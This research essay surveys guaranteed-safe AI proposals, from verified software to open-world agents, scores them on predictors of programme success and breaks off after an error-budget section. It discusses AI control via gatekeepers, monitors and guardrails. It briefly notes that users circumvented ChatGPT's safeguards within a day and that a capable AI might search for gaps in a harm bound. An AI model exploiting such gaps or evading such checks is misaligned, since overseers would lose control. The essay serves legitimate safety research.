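# Guaranteed-safe AI proposals scored on the features that predict whether research programmes succeed

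## How a safety guarantee is built, and the five proposals to be judged

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee about the harm they can do. The guarantee is usually a number, such as "the chance of a serious accident is below one in a thousand", and people other than the developer can check the reasoning behind it. That reasoning starts from a written description of how the world responds to the system and a written statement of what counts as safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Several of its seventeen authors already had agendas of this kind. Four of them, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, trace the paper to the Bletchley summit on AI safety, where they saw how much their plans had in common. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI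 Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas.

The complaint behind all this is about testing. Developers of large AI models mostly look for bad behaviour by trying the model out and by red-teaming, which means setting people or programs to provoke a failure. When testers find nothing, the failure may be absent or they may have missed it. Dalrymple and colleagues point to ChatGPT: OpenAI evaluated it for months, and users got round its safety measures within a day of release. A long test record helps, but only while conditions stay as they were. A self-driving car with a million safe miles behind it has shown a low failure rate among drivers who behave as they did during the test, and drivers may get pushier once they are used to it. For something better the authors look to civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers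 built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and with a proper theory of structures the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. (A bridge, admittedly, does not search for the flaw in the calculation.)

### The three components, and what they must cover

A guaranteed-safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions may affect its environment, usually with a probability for each possible effect. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model.

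A verifier needs a world model to check for harm, because harm lies in outcomes. Without one, it can check only how outputs relate to inputs, for instance that a chatbot never prints a particular chemical formula. Whether medical advice hurts the person who follows it depends on factors such as their body and their other medicines. A specification can include these factors only if the world model contains them.

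The appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts the definition into symbols. A policy π is the system's rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the system's next observation and the world's next state. It returns a set because the modeller may know only a range for the odds. A safety specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm. The verifier V computes ψ(π, m), or at least upper and lower bounds on it. A guaranteed-safe AI system is the package ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, provided the verifier's output falls in a permitted set, such as "no higher than 0.001".

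The package deliberately does not specify where π came from. π may be hand-written code or a neural network that nobody can interpret. A developer can use the strongest AI available to produce the policy, a plan or a piece of code without trusting that AI, because the guarantee applies to what the verifier has checked.

The verifier can provide guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for every input. The next strongest is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning that the true probability never exceeds the stated bound. The definition also allows a weaker option, an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value as more computation is spent. After any finite amount of computation, the estimate may still be too low, and convergence alone is not enough to determine by how much.

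Dalrymple and colleagues seem uneasy about this too. They grade verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). Inference that only converges gets a 6, or an 8 if it comes with a formula for how much of the space of possibilities remains uncovered after a finite run. A sound bound gets a 9. They write that strong guarantees need an 8 or better. So a converging estimate can meet the family's definition and still score too low for a strong guarantee, which matters a great deal for one of the five proposals below.

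The most demanding requirement for a developer is that the world model should include all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate them, that is, allow for more than can really happen. If the model includes every real behaviour, safety in the model carries over to the world. The amount of modelling required depends on which effects are relevant. A verified file-compression program's model can leave out the weather, for example, but a household robot's model can hardly leave out toddlers. Because the same definition covers jobs of such different sizes, a verdict on the family as a whole would be little guide to any one member.

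Under the definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. Choosing between a risk threshold of 0.001 and one of 0.000001 is therefore a political decision that mathematicians should not make alone.

### One guarantee, worked through

Suppose an AI controller is meant to keep a quantity below a danger line 10 steps above its starting point. At each tick, the quantity moves up one step with probability 1/3 and down one step with probability 2/3. It drifts down on average, so it usually stays safe, but an unlucky streak could still carry it to the line. How likely is it ever to get there?

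Going through the possible histories one by one is hopeless, since there are infinitely many. A proof certificate avoids the need. Give every position a score:

V = 2^(−distance to danger)

The score is 1 at the danger line, 1/2 one step below it, 1/4 two steps below it, and 2^(−10), or 1/1024, at the start. A step up doubles the score and a step down halves it. The average score after one step is therefore

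(1/3) × 2V + (2/3) × V/2 = (2/3)V + (1/3)V = V

So the score does not grow on average, wherever the quantity happens to be. Now imagine an enormous number of copies of the process, and freeze each copy the moment it reaches danger. The average score over all copies was 1/1024 at the start and is still 1/1024 after any number of steps. Every frozen copy contributes a full 1 to that average, and no copy contributes less than 0. The frozen copies can therefore make up at most 1/1024 of the total. This holds however long the process runs, so the chance of ever reaching danger is at most 1/1024, about 0.001. (Here the bound happens to be exact, because the copies that escape drift ever lower and their scores shrink to nothing. Most certificates give a ceiling with some slack in it.)

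The world model in this example is the rule that the process starts 10 steps below the danger line and moves one step at a time, up with probability 1/3 and down with probability 2/3. The safety specification is that the chance of ever reaching the danger line is at most 0.001. The proof certificate is the function V, and checking it means confirming that V is never negative, equals 1 at the danger line, does not grow on average, and starts at or below 0.001. The trusted base is everything the guarantee assumes without proof. It includes whatever does the arithmetic and, most importantly, the figure of 1/3, since the bound does not apply to a real process with worse odds.

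Finding a certificate is harder than checking it. Somebody had to think of using powers of 2, but anyone who can do fractions can confirm that it works, whether the idea came from a professor or an AI with doubtful motives. Mathematicians call a score that does not grow on average a supermartingale. Nobody could write one by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of the British research programme she directs, Ammann proposes training neural networks to find such certificates and using a small trusted program to check them.

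The same arithmetic gives a gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI system act only when the action is shown to meet the specification. Suppose the controller can choose among actions, each with its own probability p of pushing the quantity up a step and 1 − p of pushing it down. The score does not grow on average as long as 2p + (1 − p)/2 ≤ 1, which simplifies to p ≤ 1/3. A gatekeeper that blocks every action with p above 1/3 keeps the whole history under the 0.001 bound, regardless of the order in which the controller chooses its actions or how capable it is. The gatekeeper does not need an exact value for p. If it has only a range, such as 1/5 to 1/3, it can check the top of the range, which is the simplest form of over-approximation.

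Small changes to the example give the other kinds of guarantee. Adding a mechanical stop that holds the quantity at step 9 gives a proof that danger is impossible. Simulating the process instead of using a certificate gives an estimate that converges slowly. A tester who ran 1,000 simulations would have a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no accidents, and might well report a risk of zero.

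### The five proposals

Dalrymple and colleagues describe their family of approaches as a portfolio of complementary efforts. Five proposals, labelled A to E here, cover most of its range. They differ mainly in how much of the world the world model must represent.

### A. Software and hardware with machine-checked proofs

Formal methods, the techniques for stating and proving properties of programs, hardware and control systems mathematically, have always required a lot of skilled labour. Proposal A would have AI do this work. It is meant to produce software and chip designs with proofs that a small independent program can check. Ammann argues that this is urgent because an hour of work by AI agents can now yield more code than a human team once produced in months, and the ability to verify it has not kept pace.

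The first example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is translating a program from one language to another, such as from C to Rust. The specification requires that the new program do what the old one did and contain no security holes of certain named classes. The world model is thin, covering only which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. In a more ambitious version, an AI "software engineer" works out what a piece of ageing infrastructure is for, settles the specification with the people who depend on it, and writes a bug-free replacement. Working out the purpose is the weak point, because the old code is full of bugs and something has to distinguish intended behaviour from accidental behaviour.

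Delivery would mean that organisations run verified components of useful size, and that skilled attackers fail to break them within the stated threat model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, is paying for a contest that comes close to that test. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated 20 May, opened the contest. According to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call, each "blue team" gets £2.5m to £3.5m to create a cybersecurity product, which AI verifies and a red team attacks with AI tools. ARIA takes applications in quarterly batches, with a cut-off as recent as 31 October 2026, so the teams have had little time to produce results.

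### B. A gatekeeper for one physical system

ARIA's original 2024 plan was instead to build a gatekeeper for AI working in a cyber-physical system, meaning software that controls or plans a physical process such as a power grid. ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The promised output is an AI system that runs or plans one such process under a checked bound on harm.

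Suppose the process is balancing an electricity grid. Domain experts, with help from frontier AI, write a mathematical model of the grid. They agree on a specification, perhaps an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Training produces a controller and a certificate for it, which is a more complex version of V above. The gatekeeper checks the certificate before the controller may act. A monitor then checks whether the grid still behaves as the model predicts, and a backup controller takes over if it doesn't. The backup is needed because switching a controller off is often dangerous, as it would be in a moving car.

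B looks feasible because the system is limited in scope. A grid operator can list most of what matters and has instruments on many of those things. Delivery would mean that a gatekeeper is working on a real grid, supply chain or clinical trial, and that the operator relies on the gatekeeper's bound and gains enough from the AI to justify the trouble. ARIA looks for uses worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

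ARIA remains the main party here, but since it changed course in 2026 it has put cybersecurity first and left richer physical systems until the tools mature. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, still describes work with industrial partners on cutting costs and delivering more drugs on time.

### C. Provably compliant hardware and software

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start with the machines that AI runs on and acts through. They propose a hierarchy of devices and programs that provably meet formal specifications. The bottom layer is compliant hardware, such as a graphics processor that will not run a program without a proof of compliance, or a plane that will not fly into buildings. This hardware runs proof-carrying code, which is software that can produce, on demand, a proof that it meets its specification. "Provable contracts" extend the idea to physical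 actions by having secure hardware check each action against the rules before it happens, much as a blockchain contract releases money only once its conditions are met. Other contracts control how the rules can be changed, for instance by a vote.

Their example is a terrorist group that wants to use AI to design and release a virus. Under C, the design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans, and neither the laboratory's synthesiser nor the drones meant to spread the virus would run without a proof of safety. The attack would have to get past all three checks, each enforced physically rather than by the threat of legal punishment.

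C would get there in three steps. AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge, AI rewrites them as proof-carrying code, and a global industry standard requires powerful hardware to run only such code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the second step to mostly replace neural networks. They argue that networks are superb at learning, but once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary verified code can run it just as well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the same kind of rewriting as a form of capability reduction. A physicist can program the rocket-steering method she has discovered, but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother. If much of AI's value comes from abilities like recognising faces, C gives up more than Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge.

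They also call C the only path to controllable AI. Their argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if no proof of safety exists, there must be a way to violate safety, which a capable enough adversary may find. This holds for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. If the description has gaps, the theorem guarantees only that a violation exists in some machine that fits the description, which may not be the machine actually built.

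C could be delivered in stages. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest AI hardware that works only inside a fixed area, programs with an expiry date, and processors that stop when a regulator stops sending them digital tokens. Any of these would be useful alone. The full proposal needs the worldwide standard, because an attacker could get round it with powerful non-compliant chips from a single supplier. No organisation appears to be running C as a programme. The paper ends with a list of challenge problems for readers. Some of the parts could come from elsewhere, because ARIA's list of possible applications includes processor designs and firmware verified against models of the hardware.

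### D. A learned model that bounds the chance of harm

In proposal D, the world model is a large machine-learned system. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain the data, another uses those theories to answer questions, and both explicitly track their uncertainty. They propose using it as a research tool for human scientists, as an aid to building smarter AI more safely, and as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI agents propose. The guardrail role places it in the guaranteed-safe family, and the guardrail is meant to compute a bound on the probability of harm for each action at the moment of acting.

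*AI Safety* (2026) uses the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Scientist AI predicts the risks, and the software around it compares the predictions with thresholds the operator set in advance. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes how to turn a prediction into a bound using several theories of the world. Suppose three theories put the chance of harm from the patch at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.02. If one of them is true but nobody knows which, 0.02 is a safe ceiling, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 refuses the patch. The system handles doubt about the specification similarly, by considering several readings of it instead of committing to one that may be wrong. However, a single theory that overestimates the risk can block a harmless patch, and the ceiling gives no protection if none of the theories is true.

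A guardrail with its own aims would be worse than no guardrail. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces this danger to training models as assistants, because a model that learns to please people also learns to prefer some effects of its answers to others. Scientist AI's training is instead consequence-invariant, meaning the system can forecast how an action would change the world, but training does not reward it for causing that change. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* adds a generator that can propose ideas creatively and a neutral estimator that checks them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for such a system.

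The guarantee relies on convergence, meaning that with more computing power the trained network becomes more likely to come close to the single correct answer. This is the weakest kind of assurance the definition allows. Delivering the guarantee would therefore take both a guardrail in front of a capable agent and a statement of how wrong the guardrail's probabilities could be after the finite training it has had. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*), is doing the work. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* presented the formal argument to the public in July 2026.

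### E. A general agent in the open world

The last proposal is for a general-purpose agent, free to act across many domains, with a guarantee that covers everything relevant it might affect. Dalrymple's version is the Open Agency Architecture. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* credits Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model as a forerunner. In Drexler's model, separate parts of an AI system write the specification, solve the problem and check the solution.

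This proposal resembles the gatekeeper of proposal B but differs in its world model, because here no operator can list what matters. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an agent that designs geoengineering schemes to stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems. Its world model would need to cover the climate under every intervention the agent might propose, the ecosystems that depend on that climate and probably the governments that might object. People are hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety under all of them. That keeps the model readable, but fewer actions pass. In the most ambitious case, they imagine world models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics, built in layers, the way physicists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

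Delivering E would mean building an agent that does useful work and is not confined to a single domain, under a bound on harm that an outside body can audit. A success confined to one grid or one factory would count for B. Nobody appears to be building the whole of E, though several groups work on pieces of it. ARIA's theory teams want a common mathematical language in which engineers can combine discrete, continuous, random and unknown behaviour in one model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that predict well and can be formally analysed, so that an agent can notice and correct departures from the specification while it operates. The paper presents this as a vision, supported by earlier results such as world models learned with a measurable error.

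## Which features predict that a research programme delivers

Anyone choosing among these five proposals has to rely on predictors, which are features of a research programme that are visible before the outcome and make success more or less likely. Researchers and auditors have looked for predictors in vaccination, weapons, energy technology and academic biology. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on AI safety programmes, so applying them to guaranteed-safe AI means arguing by analogy, and some of the analogies are better than others.

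### Why vaccines improved and reading lessons mostly didn't

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University published three rules in *Nature* for telling which social problems new technology can fix soon. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises their article. Sarewitz and Nelson compare preventing disease with teaching children to read, both of which are important and have been researched extensively. Vaccines have brought great progress against disease, but no method of teaching reading has dominated for long, and they find no compelling evidence that the teaching became more effective over a century.

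Their explanation starts with how much of the causal link between problem and solution a technology embodies. A vaccine embodies most of it. It deals with nearly all the variables that matter for preventing the disease, so it works reliably even in the United States, whose health care system they call notoriously dysfunctional. No technology embodies knowledge about reading in this way, so schools have to apply it through training, incentives and organisation, which makes improvement much harder.

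People can also agree on whether a vaccine works, so doctors, parents, insurers, manufacturers and regulators can coordinate without first having to argue about it. People have opposed vaccines on moral and practical grounds from the beginning, but this opposition has not stopped the long-term progress of vaccines, partly because the benefit is hard to dispute.

The remaining rule is that research helps most when a standardised technical core already exists. Experimenters guided by folk wisdom produced the first vaccine more than two centuries ago, and scientists have been improving on it since. Sarewitz and Nelson think research is much better at such improvement than at working out the foundations of a problem, such as how people learn.

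When a problem fails these tests, Sarewitz wants funders to describe the work as exploration that could succeed only in the long term and has a significant chance of failure. The work may still deserve funding, but nobody should promise that it will produce a solution.

The rules apply fairly directly to guaranteed-safe AI. The world model has to contain the chain of cause and effect from an AI system's action to a harm, the safety specification is the criterion for success, and formal methods are the technical core. A proof certificate is the part most like a vaccine, because it works the same way for everyone who checks it. Deciding what counts as safe for a whole city looks more like teaching reading.

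As evidence, though, the rules amount to an argument from two cases whose outcomes the authors already knew. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that meeting the rules neither guarantees progress nor is necessary for it. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no body of theory behind him and no standard device to improve, and his first results were accidental. They recommend using the rules as a screen for unpromising routes, with experts rating each technology between 0 and 1 on each rule. (Their formula gives a technology no promise at all if it scores zero on any single rule, which would presumably have sunk Volta.)

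### Starting with technology that already works

The best numbers on technical maturity come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Its *Best Practices* (1999) followed 23 technologies into the products meant to use them. Nineteen were in five weapon programmes, three were at Ford and one was at the satellite maker Hughes. The auditors asked the managers how ready each technology had been when it entered a product's design.

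The managers answered using technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9. GAO explains them with the example of an aircraft radio. At level 3, engineers have analysed the idea and tested a few elements, such as a circuit. At level 5, hand-built versions of all the basic parts work together, wired up on a sheet of plywood. At level 6, a generic model works in the laboratory. At level 7, a model that looks like the final radio works aboard a stand-in aircraft. At level 8, the finished radio works alongside the other equipment in the intended cockpit. It reaches level 9 after several successful test missions.

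Programmes whose key technologies were at levels 6 to 8 at launch met their targets for cost, schedule and performance, or were on course to meet them. Programmes that accepted technologies at level 5 or lower had significant overruns. GAO had usable figures for four products.

| Product | Readiness at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
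| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | none | none |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | none | none |

The real relationship is probably less clear than this pattern suggests. GAO picked firms with a reputation for developing advanced products quickly. The managers rated their technologies in retrospect, and a manager whose helicopter had doubled in price may have remembered its sensors as less ready than they seemed at the time. Changes in scope and funding may also have contributed to the Comanche's overrun. Both products without overruns came from private firms and both with overruns came from the US Army, so some other difference between the firms and the army could explain the results. Two military programmes are weak evidence against that explanation. The Virginia class submarine and an amphibious assault vehicle took an approach similar to that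 of the firms, and both had stayed within 15 per cent of their estimates, although they were still at an early stage.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) covered 62 programmes, nearly all of them military projects of the same broad kind, so the comparison is fairer. Where technologies were mature at the start of development, estimated research and development costs rose by an average of 2.6 per cent and delays averaged under one month. Where they were immature, costs rose by an average of 32.3 per cent and delays averaged over 20 months. Only 16 per cent of the programmes had shown all their critical technologies to be mature at the start, so the averages for mature technologies come from a small group. Their work may also have been easier, since a team that uses only proven technology has probably set out to build something less ambitious. That hardly matters when predicting whether a programme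 will deliver what it promised, but it matters a lot when deciding which goals are worth setting.

The latest figures, in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), cover a fast track on which the Pentagon expects programmes to finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. Of eight such programmes still on the track, seven have still not matured them. The F-15EX fighter entered at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years, but as an update of an existing aircraft it had a rather easier task. Eleven programmes began without identifying their critical technologies, so nobody could say how mature these were, which is a worry for anyone who judges a programme by its own plans.

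Waiting for a technology to mature before starting a programme mostly moves the hard work earlier. Ford spent about a decade on voice controls before it put them in the Jaguar, and Hughes delayed its satellite for more than ten years until the solar cells were ready. Low maturity is therefore a good reason to distrust a guaranteed-safe AI programme's delivery date, but a much weaker reason to think the idea will never work. Mature technology can also fail for other reasons; Ford's managers rejected a night-vision system at maturity level 8 because it missed its cost target.

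### Patience, pressure and who is in charge

The evidence conflicts on how closely to manage the development of an immature technology. Supporters of close management usually cite ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA, and the agencies that have copied it. Most public funders largely leave researchers alone after awarding a grant, but at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version, programme staff can expand, shrink or end a project while it is running.

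In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) examined the agency's internal data to see how staff use this power. Staff often change projects, especially their timelines, and react more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects with a shortened timeline or a reduced budget were less likely to produce short-term outputs than projects that ended up about the same size. Final size has to be taken into account because smaller projects would produce less anyway. The result could reflect staff spotting weak projects early, but cuts themselves also reduce output, and data of this kind cannot fully separate the two explanations. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make mission-driven public research more productive, provided that the funder also accepts high risk at the start.

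Researchers have studied other parts of the ARPA model even less. ARPA-style agencies let individual directors choose projects, while most public funders rely on panels of outside experts. More than 65 years after ARPA was founded, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) described their paper, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, as the first quantitative study of how such discretion affects a funding portfolio.

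A better study supports the case for patient funding. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding biology in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funds a defined project for three to five years and is unforgiving at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, funds a person, usually for five years at a time. It lets that person change direction, gives detailed feedback and is lenient at the first review. Researchers it drops get two more years of funding while they look for other support.

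The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because these scientists were already outstanding, the economists compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes rather than with average biologists. They then used weighting to make the two groups more alike. They estimated each scientist's probability p of an HHMI appointment from gender, career age, type of laboratory, earlier funding and earlier papers. In one version of the method, each prize winner has weight p/(1 − p), so a winner with an even chance of appointment has weight 1 and a winner with a one-in-ten chance has weight 1/9. The economists also used a second method, which compares how each scientist's work changed after the appointment with how the prize winners' work changed.

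HHMI investigators published 39 per cent more papers than comparable prize winners, and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than any they had written before their appointment. One would expect fewer of these failures if HHMI had merely picked rising stars, so the investigators seem to have taken more risks. But the weighting can correct only for differences that the economists could measure, and HHMI's generous research budgets may explain some of the results.

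The paper opens with the geneticist Mario Capecchi. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised him to drop a project on gene targeting. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the result.

This is in tension with setting tight milestones. ARPA-E staff cut back projects that are going badly, while HHMI seems to get its results partly by not doing so in the early years. HHMI's approach might help because, according to the theory that Azoulay and colleagues set out to test, a researcher who expects one bad year to end a project will choose a safe one to begin with.

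The studies conflict partly because they count different things as success. HHMI's gains are in highly cited papers, on subjects that scientists were free to change. A brilliant change of direction is a success at HHMI, but it would be a failure for a programme that had promised a gatekeeper for the electricity grid. The stage of the work matters too. In the more successful cases that GAO reviewed in 1999, a research organisation kept the technology until at least level 6 and treated failed tests as normal. Strict cost and schedule targets applied only after the technology had gone into a product. Prompt feedback is also part of the theory behind HHMI's approach, because researchers without it may waste years on a dead end. Milestones that show how the work is going should therefore be useful under either approach, but milestones that end the work at its first failure are dangerous.

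The effect of secure funding is harder to isolate, because HHMI combined long terms with freedom and good feedback. According to GAO, the Pentagon typically did not pay its research organisations to take a technology past level 5, the feasibility stage, while weapon programmes had far bigger budgets. Researchers therefore had to move immature technology into a weapon programme to keep it funded. A guaranteed-safe AI programme could face the same gap between a convincing laboratory demonstration and a system that an operator would be willing to use.

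It is unclear whether keeping the same leader makes a programme more or less likely to deliver. ARIA usually appoints its programme directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) argues that the deadline makes directors bolder and forces them to cut projects that aren't working, and it rejects the assumption that continuity produces progress. Its example is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple handed over to Ammann after almost three years. The article is also a recruitment notice, and its evidence is staff testimony. It mentions that Ammann had helped to shape the programme from the start, so ARIA seems to have valued some continuity.

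### How much weight the evidence can bear

Most of these findings rest on very few cases. The three rules come from one comparison, the readiness table covers only four products, and the HHMI study is careful but covers only 73 people in one branch of science.

Another problem is that people disagree about which programmes succeeded, even after the results are in. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, the agency objects to a *Nature Energy* study of its start-ups because the study left out companies that grew from university research it had sponsored. The verdict also depends on when it is made. GAO reports that OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, spent more than 13 years and $7 billion in development before the US Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling it in late 2025. For most of that time, any survey would have recorded it only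 as running late.

Famous programmes are also a biased sample. Writers on research policy keep returning to vaccines and DARPA because these worked. If nine of ten celebrated programmes had a bold director with wide discretion, but so did 90 of 100 forgotten failures, having such a director would not predict success. A study of celebrated programmes alone could not reveal this. GAO's annual reviews are valuable partly because they include programmes that went badly.

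The most serious gap in this evidence for guaranteed-safe AI is that hardly any of the programmes studied set out to guarantee anything. Ordinary programmes can often make up for a shortfall in one area with a surplus in another, but a guarantee may not allow that. A helicopter that arrives late and over budget can still fly, whereas a bound on harm that omits one important route to harm may be worth very little, because a capable AI system or a human attacker can look for the omission. The nearest precedent is probably HACMS, a DARPA programme that used formal methods to protect vehicles from hackers, but a single programme is limited evidence.

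### Seven features on a scale from 0 to 4

The evidence is too limited to support more than a coarse scale. The scale below rates seven features from 0 to 4, with written anchors for 0, 2 and 4. Scores of 1 and 3 are for cases that fall between two anchors.

| Feature | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment can be modelled | Nobody can list the effects that matter for safety | A model predicts normal operation well, but experts know of relevant effects it leaves out, or cannot bound its error | The model includes every effect relevant to the specification, and real behaviour has stayed within its stated ranges, even in unusual conditions |
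| Safety can be stated | People have only a general word for what they want, such as "harmless" | A formal specification covers some important harms, and experts can name others that it misses | The people affected accept a complete formal specification, and determined critics have found no harmful behaviour that satisfies it |
| Proof methods are mature | No method gives the required kind of guarantee, even for a toy problem | Methods work in the laboratory on simplified or much smaller systems | Users already rely on such guarantees for systems of the required size and type |
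| Feedback is fast | Errors come to light only after years, or through a disaster | Simulations or stand-in systems expose many errors within months | Tests in realistic use expose most errors within days |
| Milestones are testable | The plan lists activities, such as papers and workshops | Milestones have dates and criteria, but the team judges its own results or can pass without solving the hard part | Outsiders can run a published pass-or-fail test that includes the hard part |
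| Funding is secure | Nobody pays for the work as a programme | One funder has paid for the next stage and could leave after it | Funders or users have committed enough money to reach delivery, and the work would survive the loss of any one of them |
| Leadership is stable | Nobody is responsible for the whole | A capable leader is in charge, but the goal or the expertise depends heavily on that person | The goal and the core expertise have survived a change of leader, or a prepared successor makes this very likely |

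Each proposal has to meet the anchors for what it promises to deliver. The same proof technique might therefore earn a 4 for a file-compression program and a 1 for an agent operating in the open world. Only what exists in December 2026 counts, so a plan to build a model earns nothing on the first row. When the evidence supports either of two neighbouring scores, the proposal gets the lower one. The scores only rank programmes. A programme with a 4 for funding is better placed than one with a 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as likely to deliver.

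The scoring anchors for proof methods have the firmest basis because they follow technology readiness levels. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to level 1 or 2, a 2 to about level 5, and a 4 to level 8 or 9. In GAO's 1999 cases, the line between meeting estimates and overrunning them fell between levels 5 and 6, just above a score of 2. The anchors for modelling and for stating safety rely on Sarewitz and Nelson, so they are based more on argument than on counted cases.

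Feedback and milestones are separate features because a programme can have a clear test that takes ten years to run. GAO's account of OCX gives some support for scoring feedback. In 2019, GAO's auditors found that the programme had not incorporated comments from users, and the list of unsolved problems kept growing. Under the milestone anchors, a programme earns credit for tests that outsiders can run. Because of the HHMI results, it earns no credit for short deadlines or for harsh penalties after an early failure.

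Leadership has the weakest evidence of the seven features. ARIA may well be right that changing directors does no harm, so a programme scores a 4 if its goal and expertise would survive a new director. Having the same director for a long time does not in itself raise the score.

A goal is well-posed if it is precise enough that people would agree whether a programme had reached it. A safety guarantee can fall short of this in two ways, so we score separately whether the world can be modelled and whether safety can be defined. Everyone agrees that a dose of medicine must not kill the patient, but it is hard to predict what the dose will do in a particular body. Better measurement helps with that problem. It does little for a program that chooses books for a school library, where the environment fits in a spreadsheet but parents may never agree on which choices are acceptable, so negotiation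 is needed. Separate scores also let us test the common view that modelling the world and defining safety are the parts most likely to fail, which could be right about one and wrong about the other.

Splitting well-posedness into two features makes it count twice in a plain average. These features also overlap, since a specification can mention only what the world model contains. A harm that nobody can model therefore counts only against the environment score, so that a proposal isn't penalised twice for the same gap. The safety score depends on whether people could state the safety property, and agree on it, if the model contained everything they needed.

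## Can the environment be modelled well enough?

A proof certificate bounds the chance of harm in a world model, which may differ from the chance of harm in the real world. An error budget helps show how much this difference matters by dividing the total risk of harm among the proof, the world model and the specification.

### The error budget

Harm can come about in three ways. The system may violate the safety specification while the world behaves as the model allows. The world may do something that the model rules out. Or everything may go according to the model and the specification, and somebody gets hurt anyway because the specification permitted it. Every harmful event fits at least one of these descriptions, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. So

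chance of harm ≤ ε + δ + γ

where ε is the chance of a violation inside a valid model, δ is the chance that reality leaves the model, and γ is the chance of harm that the specification permits. The three need not be independent. A proof certificate puts a ceiling on ε alone. Since γ is a matter for whoever writes the specification, take it as zero for now.

Suppose δ is 10^−2 and a team proves that ε is at most 10^−6. The chance of harm is then at most 0.010001. If the team spends another few years on a proof a thousand times stronger, which lowers the bound on ε to 10^−9, the total falls to 0.010000001, an improvement of about one part in ten thousand. Halving δ instead would have lowered the total to 0.005001.

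No proof can establish δ, so the team has to estimate it from observation. If reality stays within the model in n independent trials, the team can be 95 per cent confident that δ is below about 3/n, because a larger δ would have produced at least one departure from the model at least 95 per cent of the time. Showing that δ is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 trials without a departure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. The trials also have to resemble the conditions to come. The proposals therefore still depend on testing, although they began as a response to its limits. This testing is more efficient, because engineers can compare a model's predictions with events continuously, without waiting for an accident, and can use a model they have checked once for many controllers.

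Risk also builds up over time, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this in a footnote. If the model has at most a chance e of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − e)^n. With e at one in 10,000, that minimum probability is about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps but 37 per cent over 10,000, which a controller acting once a second completes in less than three hours.

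The budget may overstate risk in one respect, because it counts every departure from the model as a harm. If only one departure in ten hurts anybody, a δ of 0.01 contributes 0.001. That discount is reasonable for bad weather and worn bearings, but much less safe with a capable AI system or a human attacker, who may search for the harmful departures.

### The random walk with the wrong odds

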